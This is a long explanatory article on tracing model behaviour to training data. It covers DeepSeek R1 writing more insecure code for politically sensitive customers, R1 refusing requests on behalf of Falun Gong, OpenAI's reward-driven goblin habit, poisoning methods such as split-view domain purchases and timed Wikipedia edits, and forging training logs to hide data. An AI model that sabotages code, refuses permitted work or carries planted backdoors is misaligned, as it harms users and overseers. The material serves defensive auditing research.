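Without any added detail, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. When the system prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2%. This is a rise of 8.2 percentage points, or a relative increase of 43%, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%. The company says several cues, including mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and the Falun Gong religious movement, had statistically significant effects, but it does not name the test it used.

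A standard test gives some idea of how strong the Tibet result is. Assume 250 independent answers with the cue and 250 without it. The overall rate is then 23.1%, and

z = (0.272 − 0.190) / √(0.231 × 0.769 × (1/250 + 1/250)) ≈ 2.2.

This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.03, meaning that if the cue made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about 3% of such experiments. That would pass the usual 5% threshold if CrowdStrike had chosen this one cue in advance. However, the design allows 120 comparisons with the plain prompt, and about six should pass by chance even if no cue has any effect. The simplest correction divides 5% by 120, which gives a threshold of about 0.0004 that the Tibet result does not meet.

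The arm sizes in this calculation are an assumption. The 27.2% figure is consistent with 250 answers, since it is exactly 68 out of 250, but CrowdStrike does not state how many answers its 19% covers. A larger baseline would not bring the p-value below the corrected threshold, because it would still be about 0.001 even if 19% were the exact long-run rate.

The five answers to each task are not independent either, because some tasks are harder to do securely than others. The 250 answers could therefore give no more information than a much smaller independent sample. But both versions used the same tasks, so comparing the results task by task could be more sensitive than this analysis. CrowdStrike may also have combined all the prompts that mention Tibet. If it used 3,000 answers with the cue and 3,000 without, a rise of four percentage points would pass even the strict threshold. Too few figures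 were published to confirm or refute the claim of significance.

The result also depends on the baseline. The 19% comes from prompts that mention no customer, but the Tibet prompt also mentions an industrial control system. Good comparisons would be prompts that mention an industrial control system with no location, which CrowdStrike's list of prompt details includes, or one based in the United States. The company does not publish a rate for either. The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries* gives earlier figures from CrowdStrike's tests, with a rate of about 23% for standard requests. With that baseline, the same calculation would give a z of about 1.1, which is well within the range of chance.

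Other results are harder to attribute to chance. Tom's Hardware reports from the earlier figures that 42.1% of the code was flawed when the customer was the Islamic State, and that R1 refused 61% of such requests. That refusal rate would leave about 98 of 250 answers to score. The difference from a baseline of 23% would still give a z of about 3.6, close to the corrected threshold. But the Islamic State is not a particularly Chinese concern. This result suggests R1 may write worse code for any group associated with wrongdoing in its training data, which could happen without special political training.

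The clearest evidence about the weights comes from the refusals. R1 refused 45% of requests on behalf of Falun Gong, whereas Western models almost always complied. Sometimes R1's written reasoning described the group as sensitive and then set out a detailed plan for the code, but the final answer was still a refusal. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded model without DeepSeek's app or online service, so no outside filter could have blocked the answers. The tendency to refuse must therefore be in the weights, although this does not show that the less secure code has the same origin.

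CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to assess why the code varied. It thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained the model to write insecure code. It tentatively suggests that training R1 to follow Chinese political rules gave certain names negative associations, and that the insecure code was a side effect similar to emergent misalignment. The report includes no experiment that tests this explanation.

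CrowdStrike's test of a smaller model could help identify the stage. DeepSeek had made that model by training Meta's Llama on answers written by R1, and it showed largely the same pattern, often in a more extreme form. If the original Llama lacks the pattern, it must have come from R1's answers. CrowdStrike gives no results for Llama by name and no rates of vulnerable code under political cues for any Western model, so this comparison still needs to be done. Lawfare reports only a baseline rate for a Western open model, 16% against R1's 19%. Testing DeepSeek-V3-Base, the published pretrained model from which DeepSeek made R1, would be another way to separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training.

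### Attempts to repeat the result

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the experiment on R1. The closest study is *What's in America's Code?* (2026) by Booz Allen, an American government contractor. It used almost the same prompt template on five newer models. When the prompt described the customer as a US government agency, the vulnerability score for an administration tool rose by 130% for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, 20% for MiniMax M2.5 and 5% for DeepSeek V4-Pro. It stayed the same for Kimi K2.5 and fell by 18% for Claude Opus 4.6, the only American model tested.

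These numbers neither confirm nor contradict the R1 result, because the cue is different. Booz Allen did test Tibet, Falun Gong and other political cues, and harmless ones such as a local restaurant. It reports that some sensitive topics led to refusals or noticeably more vulnerable code, but doesn't say how often the code was vulnerable.

The data in Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* are also thin. According to its technical appendix, the team scored only 1,016 of 3,389 test runs for vulnerabilities, because of refusals. Spread evenly over five models and 27 cues, that would be fewer than eight scored answers per combination. Refusals can also distort the comparison. If a model declines the more difficult or sensitive tasks under one cue, the remaining answers no longer come from the same mix of tasks as those under other cues.

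Some tests used longer descriptions of the user, and these differ in more than nationality. The American description includes a promise of a rigorous security review and a list of US security standards, while the neutral one includes no security guidance. The appendix also states that the models refused every China-related request in one set of paired tests, but its chart shows DeepSeek V4-Pro refusing only 8% of such tasks.

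Booz Allen acknowledges that it has no proof the flaws are intentional and calls its results a snapshot from a single experiment. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026) notes that the firm sells AI evaluation services. That is a reason to want an independent repeat, especially as the firm's report recommends banning the Chinese models from government use.

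Hirundo, an AI security company, has since found a similar effect in Qwen3-Coder. It found vulnerabilities in 70% of the applications the model wrote for an American defence contractor and 59% of those it wrote for a Chinese customer, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-модель Alibaba создавала уязвимый код для США чаще, чем для Китая* (2026). Arghire (2026), in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code When Told It's for US*, gives the difference as 19%, which is the relative increase from 59% to 70%.

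The gap disappeared after Hirundo changed the model's parameters, but the Russian report does not make clear whether these were weights or settings for running the model. A change to the weights would be evidence that they caused the gap, while a change to the settings would show only that the gap depends on them. Either way, making a behaviour disappear does not show which training data produced it.

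### An inside investigation: OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI had access to its own usage data, reward signals and training runs when it investigated why its models kept mentioning goblins. The first clear sign came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, when users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation and OpenAI began to look for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins and gremlins asked the team to check for both words. OpenAI reported that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers had risen by 175% since the launch, and the use of "gremlin" by 52%. This behaviour was much easier to measure than insecure code because counting words doesn't require a judge.

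The habit grew stronger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that it was concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. This option added a system prompt that asked for playful language and an enjoyment of the world's strangeness. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Mentions per response were therefore

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

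times as frequent with Nerdy as without it. This is a very large difference, but it does not show what caused it. The system prompt itself encourages whimsical language, and people who choose a nerdy assistant may ask more questions about fantasy games.

OpenAI then used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers with and without "goblin" or "gremlin" that the model had written to the same task during reinforcement learning. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to the answers with these words. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets. The smallest number that fits the percentage is 21, with 16 showing this preference, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time if the datasets were independent. OpenAI picked out this reward after looking at the data, so the caution about multiple comparisons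 applies here too.

Comparing answers to the same task rules out the explanation that some tasks call for more goblins, but it does not show that the reward responded to the word itself. Answers that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favoured the playfulness. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing "goblin" with a plainer word and rescoring the answer, but it reports no such test.

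The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but goblins also appeared without it. OpenAI compared checkpoints from over the course of training, measuring how often the model mentioned the creatures with and without the prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy training to the model's behaviour in general.

OpenAI measured both rates rising together and inferred that the behaviour had spread. Some other part of training could have raised both rates and produced much the same graph. The Nerdy reward is the most plausible cause, because the audit had shown that it favoured these words. But OpenAI does not report training a matched control, a model trained in the same way but without that reward, which would have tested the link directly.

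OpenAI also suggests a feedback loop in which the reward led the model to write more answers with goblins, some of those answers became examples for supervised fine-tuning, and training on them strengthened the habit. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". Further investigation found similar habits of mentioning raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate. The material for such a loop therefore existed, but OpenAI does not report how much those examples contributed to the habit.

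In March 2026 OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality, and GPT-5.4 Thinking's mentions of the creatures fell. This removed a system prompt but left the weights unchanged, so the fall confirms that the prompt caused many of the mentions but does not test the reward's role. GPT-5.5 is better evidence that the habit had also entered the weights, because it never launched with the Nerdy personality yet mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4.

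GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause. Its references to goblins could have come from the same reward, from fine-tuning examples written by earlier models, or from both. If the examples were the cause, comparing checkpoints within GPT-5.5 would correctly trace the behaviour to supervised fine-tuning but would not reveal the reward that had shaped the earlier models. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. Because it made both changes, the absence of goblins in a later model would not show which change was necessary.

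## What training records can and cannot establish

OpenAI could search GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data for goblins because it still had the data. To find out who or what wrote each example, it would also need data lineage, the record of where training data came from, how they changed, and which training run used them. With complete lineage, an investigator could trace a suspect example back to a web page, a contractor or an older model, and forward to the training step that used it.

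### What a useful record holds

| Stage | Entry | What an investigator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Source | Find other documents from the same site or author |
| Pretraining | Crawl date and time | Compare the text with earlier and later versions of the page |
| Pretraining | Content hash | Check that the stored copy is the one the crawler collected |
| Pretraining | Filter versions | Rerun the filters and see why they let the document through |
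| Pretraining | Sampling weight | Work out how many times the model trained on the document |
| Pretraining | Order of use | Compare the checkpoints from just before and just after |
| Fine-tuning | Dataset version | List the items that somebody added or changed since the last version |
| Fine-tuning | Author or labeller of each item | See whether the suspect items come from one person or contractor |
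| Fine-tuning | Reward version | Rescore old answers with the exact reward that training used |
| Fine-tuning | Reused model outputs | Find the older model and the prompt that produced an example |
| Fine-tuning | Access log | List the accounts that could have changed the data or the reward |

The order of use shows which documents the model trained on between two checkpoints. If a behaviour first appears in that interval, those documents are the natural place to start looking. The sampling weight matters because developers often repeat text they consider good. If they repeat a poisoned document four times, a count of separate files will understate how much poisoned text the model trained on.

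Public records have rarely gone this far. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) observes that model cards, the fact sheets developers publish with their models, tend to make general claims about training data that outsiders can't verify, especially for fine-tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning.

### How hashing and signing work

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string. The widely used SHA-256 function produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, but changing a single letter in it gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

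A developer can use hashes to protect a dataset as follows:

1. When a document arrives, the developer computes its hash and stores it with the source and the time.
2. The developer lists all the hashes in a file called a manifest, then hashes the manifest, so that one string represents the whole dataset.
3. The developer signs that string with a private key. An outside service adds the time and keeps a copy.
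4. Later, an investigator hashes the stored documents again, compares the results with the manifest, and checks the signature with the matching public key.

If someone alters a document, its hash will no longer match the one in the manifest. If they also alter the manifest, its signature will no longer verify. An insider who holds the private key could sign a new manifest, but the outside service would still have the old one.

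The developer can also build a Merkle tree by hashing the document hashes in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, and so on until one hash remains. The developer can then prove that a particular document belongs to a dataset of 300 million documents by revealing about 29 hashes, without disclosing any other document.

Hashes and signatures show that the data have not changed since the developer recorded them, but not that the data were harmless when they came in. A document that was already poisoned on arrival gets a valid hash and passes every later check against that hash.

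Comparing hashes can still narrow an investigation. If a poisoned document's hash matches the one recorded on the day of the crawl, nobody inserted the document into the stored dataset afterwards, so the investigator can focus on the website and the crawler. If the hashes don't match, the change happened after the crawl, and the access log is the most useful record.

### Content that changes between listing and download

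Some large image datasets consist only of web addresses and captions, and each user has to download the pictures. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed that an attacker could exploit this by buying the expired domain name of a listed website and putting different pictures at the old addresses. The dataset's maintainer saw harmless pictures, but anyone who later downloads from those addresses gets the attacker's. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning.

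"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimates that an attacker could control 0.01% of LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million captioned images, for $60. To test the effect without harming anyone, the researchers replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the dataset) in their own copy and trained a model on it. The model then misclassified a chosen picture as the attacker intended 60% of the time. The researchers also bought expired domains from each of ten datasets and recorded requests for the missing pictures. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

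To look for signs that somebody had already done this, Carlini and colleagues searched for websites where the pictures had changed and the domain had a new owner. In CC3M, a dataset of 3.3 million images, one site fitted this description, but its new owner was showing advertisements. Comparing exact hashes turned up two more candidates. In both cases the original owner had briefly let the registration lapse and re-encoded the pictures.

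A failed hash check is weak evidence of an attack, because website owners routinely resize, crop and re-encode pictures. Of the 2.9 million CC3M pictures still online in 2023, 1.8 million no longer matched the original files. A developer who rejects every mismatch is safe from split-view poisoning but loses more than half of the pictures. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes, would keep more of them, but an attacker can design a poisoned picture to pass it.

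When Carlini and colleagues began, only two of the ten datasets came with hashes of the images, and most of the popular download programs ignored them. Six more datasets added SHA-256 hashes after the team contacted their maintainers. The team also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the most popular downloader. But three datasets released after the paper first appeared still had no hashes when the team updated it. Many open text corpora for language models, including those behind the OLMo models, avoid the problem by distributing the text itself, so everyone receives the same files.

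Distributing a fixed copy doesn't help if the page was already poisoned when it was copied. Wikipedia publishes copies of its English edition twice a month, copying the articles in a predictable order. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict when a given article would be copied, to within about 30 minutes. An attacker could make a malicious edit just before then, and the published copy would keep it even if a volunteer reversed it an hour later. The team made no edits, but conservatively estimated that this would work for 6.5% of English articles. For the other language editions it studied, the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%.

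An investigator looking only at the live Wikipedia article would find nothing wrong. The crawl date identifies the version that was copied, and Wikipedia's edit history records the account or network address behind the edit and the minute it was made. This is one of the few cases where public records can connect a poisoned document to an author. A single edit just before the article was copied could be ordinary vandalism that happened to be well timed, but a long series of such edits would be much harder to explain by chance.

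### How many documents a random check must cover

An investigator with the full corpus might consider reading a random sample. Suppose that it holds 300 million documents and that 250 are poisoned, the number that was enough in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. The chance that a sample of n documents contains at least one poisoned document is

1 − (1 − 250/300,000,000)ⁿ.

For this to reach 95%,

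n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 250/300,000,000) ≈ 3.6 million.

Reading the documents at one minute each would take 60,000 hours, or about 30 years of full-time work. A more realistic sample of 10,000 documents has a 0.8% chance of containing a poisoned one, so a clean sample of that size is almost no evidence about whether the corpus is poisoned.

The calculation also assumes that readers would recognise a poisoned document. If they miss half, the sample has to be about twice as large. Readers can easily spot gibberish after a strange phrase, but they may miss a slanted article or a program with a subtle flaw.

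Lineage reduces the work by narrowing the search. If all 250 poisoned documents came from one website that contributed 10,000 documents, a random sample of about 120 documents from that site would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. An investigator who already knows the trigger can use a program to search the whole corpus for it instead of sampling.

### Proving which data a model trained on

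A signed dataset doesn't show that a particular model was trained on it. A developer might give investigators a clean dataset and conceal the one it used. Jia and colleagues introduced proof of learning in 2021 to show that somebody really had trained a model, and later researchers asked whether it could also show which data the model was trained on.

Each step of training uses a small batch of examples. The training program calculates a gradient for each example, which shows how changing the weights would affect the model's error on it. The program then averages the gradients and adjusts the weights:

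new weights = old weights − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_b) / b.

Here b is the number of examples in the batch, g₁ to g_b are their gradients, and η sets the size of the step. For a proof of learning, the developer keeps a log of the checkpoints, batches and settings. A verifier repeats some of the steps and measures how far the resulting weights are from the logged ones. The verifier must allow a small difference because computers round numbers and graphics chips don't always add them in the same order.

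Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, showed that such a log does not uniquely identify the training data. Each weight update depends only on the batch's average gradient, and different batches can have nearly the same average. In a model with one weight, for example, a batch with gradients of 2 and 4 has the same effect as one with gradients of 1 and 5.

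If a verifier checks a training log by recomputing its steps and allows some error, a dishonest developer can hide an example. For each step that used the example, the developer tries many batches without it and picks the one whose effect on the model is closest to the original. The developer then lists that batch in the log and leaves the checkpoints unchanged. Thudi and colleagues call this forging, and proved that for any allowed error above zero, a suitable replacement almost certainly exists if the batches are large enough and the datasets with and without the example come from the same source. A log that passes the check therefore does not prove that a particular document was absent from training.

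Forging is harder in practice. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, repeated the training steps of four small models to measure ordinary rounding error, then tried the published forging methods. When the forger had to replace every example in a batch, the mismatch from forging was at least 10,000 times the largest ordinary error in two of the three number formats tested. In bfloat16, a less precise format common in training language models, it was still about 100 times the largest ordinary error. A verifier who had measured the ordinary error would catch these forgeries.

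Replacing one example in a batch of 100 was much harder to detect. In bfloat16, the mismatch was sometimes about the same size as ordinary error. Replacing a single example is the more relevant case for poisoning, since a few hundred documents scattered through a corpus would mostly land in separate batches. But the forgeries were worse when the model predicted the hidden example poorly, so poisoned documents full of random tokens might be hard to hide. The largest model tested had fewer than six million parameters, so the results may not carry over to large language models.

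The verifier also has to decide how much error to allow. Suliman and colleagues found that using a different type of graphics chip could raise the error from about 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶. A verifier who set the limit at 10⁻⁸ would reject an honest log. The error fell to zero when they used the original chip, software and random seeds and turned off certain speed optimisations, but a verifier will often not have the original hardware.

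### Committing to the data in advance

A developer can make forging harder by fixing the order of the data before training. In the method of Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, the developer calculates a seed from the dataset itself:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r).

H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the training examples, r is a short random number, and ∘ joins strings end to end. The seed determines the model's initial weights and the order of the examples. Changing even one character in one example would produce a different seed and an unrelated order. If a developer later swapped out an example, the checkpoints would therefore fit the old order and not the new one.

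The verifier also needs to check that the checkpoints come from training on the declared data. Choi and colleagues found that a model predicts an example unusually well just after training on it, and that this advantage then fades. They measure it as

M = average loss on unseen examples − loss on the training example,

where loss is a measure of prediction error. If the log is honest, M should be highest at the checkpoint saved just after the model trained on the example. Testing 1% of the examples in this way would cost about 1.3% of the computation used for the original training. If part of the log looks suspicious, the verifier can repeat that part of the training.

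Choi and colleagues tested their method on GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter language model trained on about 8.8 billion tokens. The memorisation test exposed invented checkpoints, but it couldn't detect undeclared extra data, because the verifier can only test examples it knows about. Repeating the training did reveal computer code added to one of the 18 intervals between checkpoints. The added code made up 5% of that interval's data, or about 25 million tokens, which is roughly 50 times the most that 250 poisoned documents like those of Souly and colleagues would contain. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot yet detect small additions or planted backdoors. It also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the data don't exist until training is under way.

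The value of such a proof depends on who poisoned the data. If an outsider posted the 250 documents on the web, an honest developer would declare them without knowing they were poisoned, and the proof would confirm that the model had trained on them. If an employee secretly added the documents and left them out of the record, the proof would probably not reveal them.

The method also requires the developer to show the verifier its data and weights, which many companies would refuse to do. *ZKPROV* (2025) proposes avoiding this with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Its method links a model's answers to an authorised dataset while keeping the dataset and weights private, and avoids the heavy computation needed to prove every training step. But the authorised dataset could itself be poisoned, and an investigator without access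 to it could not check.

### Working without lineage records

If an investigator has the training text but no lineage records, the simplest option is to search the text for matches with the model's output. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, does this for the institute's OLMo models. It finds long passages in a model's answer that appear word for word in the training data and shows the documents that contain them. The search requires an index of the entire corpus, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models.

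Text matching works best when the odd output is distinctive. A search for "vegetative electron microscopy" would quickly find documents that contain the phrase, while a search for "goblin" would return an enormous number of ordinary fantasy stories. Text matching would miss the insecure code behind emergent misalignment. Even an exact match shows only that the text was available to learn from. The model could have learned the same words from another copy, or put together a common phrase by itself.

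An outsider studying a closed model might try membership inference, which uses the model's behaviour to guess whether a given text was in its training data. The usual evidence is a low loss on the text. But a model may predict a text well without having trained on it, so the investigator needs to know what the loss would have been if the text had not been in the training data.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that membership inference is unsuitable as proof. A convincing test needs a known false positive rate, which here is the probability of concluding that a model was trained on the text when it wasn't. Measuring that rate directly requires training models on the same data without the text. Outsiders don't have the data, and repeated training would be extremely expensive even for the developer.

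Researchers have tried to estimate the rate by testing texts published after the model's training data were collected. But newer texts mention different events and people, so the model may predict the older text more easily because its training data covered the same subject. Another approach compares a published text with unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues challenge this with a thought experiment in which J.K. Rowling chose Harry Potter's name at random and could have called him Leo Osborne instead. A model that had never trained on the books would still predict the published version more easily, because the web is full of reviews and fan pages about Harry Potter.

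Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that membership inference tests often identify a text as training data when the model had trained only on something very similar. If several people posted near-identical versions of a poisoned article, a positive result would not show whose version the model had learned from.

Zhang and colleagues describe sounder methods that don't require retraining. A website owner can hide a random string, called a canary, in a page before a crawler visits, and later compare the model's loss on it with the loss on other strings that were equally likely to be chosen. If the owner infers training whenever the canary's loss is among the k lowest of N possible strings, the false positive rate is at most k/N. The owner can also watermark the text by subtly favouring certain words according to a secret pattern, then look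 for the pattern in the model's output.

Canaries and watermarks have to be in place before the crawl, but a suspected trigger might serve a similar purpose. Suppose an investigator finds a random-looking string on a suspicious page and measures how strongly the model reacts to it and to 999 other strings of the same form. If the attacker chose the string at random, it has a one in 1,000 chance of getting the strongest reaction by luck. The strongest reaction would therefore be good evidence that text containing the string had reached the model, though not necessarily from that page.

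Investigators can also try to get the model to reproduce the suspect text. Zhang and colleagues accept this as strong evidence that the model was trained on the text if the passage is long and distinctive, perhaps 50 tokens or more, and the prompt doesn't reveal it. A summary is much weaker evidence, because the model could have learned the content from other pages on the same subject.

### What the law and standards require

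The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe to publish a summary of the content used to train them. In the template that the European Commission issued in July 2025, companies list the main public datasets, the crawlers they used and the period of collection. They also list the top 10% of scraped web domains by amount of content, though small companies can list fewer. The template covers user data and text generated by other models as well.

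This can show an outsider where to start looking, but it isn't detailed enough to trace a behaviour to particular documents. The template doesn't require individual web addresses, content hashes, filter versions or the order in which the developer used the data. If an attacker posted 250 documents on a small website, the domain probably wouldn't even appear in the list. The Act also requires developers to keep more detailed technical documentation for regulators, including the data's provenance and how they filtered it, but this doesn't have to describe every document either.

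Dehghantanha and Homayoun also note that high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions, must automatically record events while they operate, and that their providers must keep the logs and report serious incidents. These logs could help an investigator find a harmful system prompt or retrieved document, but they don't record what the model trained on. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the EU has postponed its high-risk requirements to December 2027 and August 2028.

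Signing is mostly voluntary. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, published a specification for signing models in 2025. The publisher signs a manifest that lists the hashes of all the model's files, and the same approach can protect a dataset. Anyone who downloads the model can then check that the files are the ones the publisher released. This check would expose a backdoor that somebody added to the weights on a download site, but not one that entered through the training data.

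To connect the model to its data, the developer would have to sign a further statement listing the hash of the weights, the dataset manifest, the training code and the order of the training data. The signature would show who made the statement and that nobody had changed it since, but somebody would still have to repeat part of the training to check that the statement was true.

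## How influence functions score training examples

Lineage can show which documents a model trained on, but not which of them produced a given behaviour. Training data attribution methods estimate how much particular training examples contributed to a model's output. Most try to estimate the leave-one-out effect, which is the change in an output from removing one example and retraining the model.

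Measuring the effect of training examples directly takes a separate training run for each one. Even checking some attributions by retraining takes a lot of computation. This check took about 5,700 GPU hours in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar. An influence function estimates the effect from the trained model alone, using the slope and curvature of its loss.

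### From a removed example to a formula

A model's loss on a text has a derivative with respect to each of the model's billions of weights. The gradient, written ∇L, is the list of these derivatives, and training uses it to adjust the weights.

The derivation, set out in full by Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, treats removal as the end of a gradual change. Let z be a training example, q the query (the output under investigation, together with its prompt), n the number of training examples and θ the model's weights. Assume that training finds the weights with the lowest average loss, then add a small extra amount ε of z's loss:

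θ(ε) minimises (1/n) × [L(z₁, θ) + … + L(zₙ, θ)] + ε L(z, θ).

Ordinary training corresponds to ε = 0. Setting ε to −1/n cancels z's own share of the average, which is the same as removing it. The formula follows in four steps:

1. At a minimum every slope is zero, so the average gradient plus ε∇L(z) equals zero.
2. When ε changes, the weights must move to keep that sum at zero. The Hessian, H, is the table of second derivatives, which shows how each slope changes as each weight moves. Therefore H × dθ/dε + ∇L(z) = 0.
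3. Solving this gives the movement of the weights, dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z), where H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian.
4. The query's loss changes by its own gradient times that movement. Multiplying by ε = −1/n gives the estimated effect of removing z:

change in L(q) ≈ (1/n) ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

The raised T means multiplying matching entries of the two lists and adding the results. On the right, ∇L(z) measures how strongly the example pushed on each weight. The inverse Hessian converts that push into movement of the weights. If the training loss curves four times as sharply in one direction as in another, the same push moves the weights a quarter as far. ∇L(q) then converts the movement into a change in the query's loss.

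Software usually drops the factor 1/n, which is the same for every example. A positive score then means that removing z would raise the loss on the query, so z supported the output. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, use the opposite sign because they measure the effect of increasing z's weight. An investigator should check which convention a tool follows before interpreting its top-ranked examples.

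### Four numbers worked by hand

Suppose the training data are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the model has a single weight θ, its guess at a typical number. If the loss on a number x is ½(x − θ)², the best fit is the mean, 4. Refitting without 10 gives 2.

We can estimate this without refitting. The gradient of the loss on 10 is θ − x = 4 − 10 = −6. The second derivative is 1 for every number, so H = 1. The fit therefore changes at a rate of dθ/dε = 6. Removing 10 means setting ε = −1/4, so the estimated change is −1.5, which gives a fit of 2.5.

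The estimate is too high because the formula approximates a curve with a straight line. The exact fit for any ε is (4 + 10ε)/(1 + ε), which falls to 2 at ε = −1/4, while the tangent at ε = 0 falls only to 2.5. The formula also uses the loss curvature from all four numbers. Removing 10 leaves three quarters of that curvature, so the fit actually falls by 1.5/0.75 = 2.

For a mean of n numbers, the estimated change is always too small by a fraction 1/n, which is a quarter with four numbers and a millionth with a million. For a neural network, the error in the estimate is not guaranteed to shrink this way, because the curvature of its loss changes as the weights move and training rarely stops at an exact minimum.

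The same method can score every example against a query. If the query is another 10, its loss is 18 and its gradient is −6.

| Training example | Its gradient | Score | Estimated change in query loss if removed | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −18 | −4.5 | −5.5 |
| 2 | 2 | −12 | −3.0 | −3.8 |
| 3 | 1 | −6 | −1.5 | −1.9 |
| 10 | −6 | 36 | 9.0 | 14.0 |

The estimated changes are all too small, but they are in the right order, so an investigator can still use that order to decide which documents to examine first.

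### Approximating the Hessian

The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight. For a model with 8 billion weights, that is 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, which would fill about 128 million terabytes at two bytes each. Inverting the matrix would be harder still, since the computation grows with the cube of the number of weights. The true Hessian may not have a usable inverse, because the loss can be flat or curve downwards in some directions. The usual remedy, Zhu and Cangelosi explain, is to replace it with the Gauss-Newton matrix, a related matrix whose curvature is never negative, and add a small constant called damping.

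Older methods approximate H⁻¹∇L(q) through repeated small corrections, without building the table. One of them, LiSSA, often needs thousands of steps, and each step takes at least as much compute as a gradient. The faster methods below simplify the curvature instead.

**Gradient similarity** leaves out the Hessian, which amounts to assuming that the loss curves equally in every direction. The score depends only on how closely the gradients of the query and the training example align. The method requires computing one gradient per example and comparing it with each query's gradient.

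A gradient contains one number for each of the model's weights, so storing one for every document is impractical. Most large-scale methods shorten gradients by random projection, which multiplies them by a fixed table of random numbers. Comparing the shortened gradients gives roughly the same results as comparing the originals.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) introduced **TrackStar** in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. It uses the variation in gradients across examples to approximate curvature. It first divides each entry in a gradient by that entry's typical size, then compresses the gradient to 65,536 numbers. Next it reduces patterns that are common in the training data or shared by the queries, such as those produced by a standard question format. Finally, it scales every gradient to the same magnitude, because otherwise long, irrelevant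 documents tend to rank highest due to their large gradients. But the resulting score measures similarity, so it no longer estimates the size of the change in loss.

Fitting TrackStar's correction takes one pass over the training data. Any number of later queries can then reuse the shortened gradients, but storing them takes a lot of space. Chang and colleagues' index of 365 million text passages took up 87 terabytes.

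**K-FAC** approximates the curvature itself. It assumes that weights in different layers don't interact, so each layer has its own smaller table. It also assumes that a layer's incoming signals are statistically independent of the slopes at its output, which allows two much smaller tables to replace the layer's table. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 17 million weights, so its full table would have 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries. The two small tables have about 34 million between them.

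K-FAC needs one pass over the data to fit these tables. **EK-FAC** adds another pass to measure the curvature more accurately along the directions K-FAC found. In their original form, both methods require full-length gradients and repeat the work for each new batch of queries. Sindlinger and colleagues reduced these requirements by combining K-FAC with random projection, and found that the extra EK-FAC pass barely changed the ranking.

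The older iterative methods aren't necessarily more accurate than EK-FAC. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) tested one of them, Arnoldi iteration, on a model with fewer than two million parameters. The method's estimates were poor, and it needed about 120 times as much computation per comparison as EK-FAC.

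### Learning from many training runs

Datamodels estimate influence by experiment. The researcher trains many models on random subsets of the data, records each one's output on the query, and fits the equation

predicted output = w₀ + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ.

Here sᵢ is 1 if example i was in the subset and 0 if it wasn't, and the fitted number wᵢ is the example's score. Khaddaj and colleagues used their 100,000 models per dataset in much this way.

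The size of the subsets affects the answer. The numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 form six pairs. The three pairs with 10 have an average fit of 6, and the three without it have an average fit of 2. The difference of 4 is twice the leave-one-out effect, because each number matters more in a smaller dataset.

Datamodels need no gradients and don't assume that training reached a minimum. But pretraining a large language model even once is very expensive, so Chang and colleagues rule them out at that scale.

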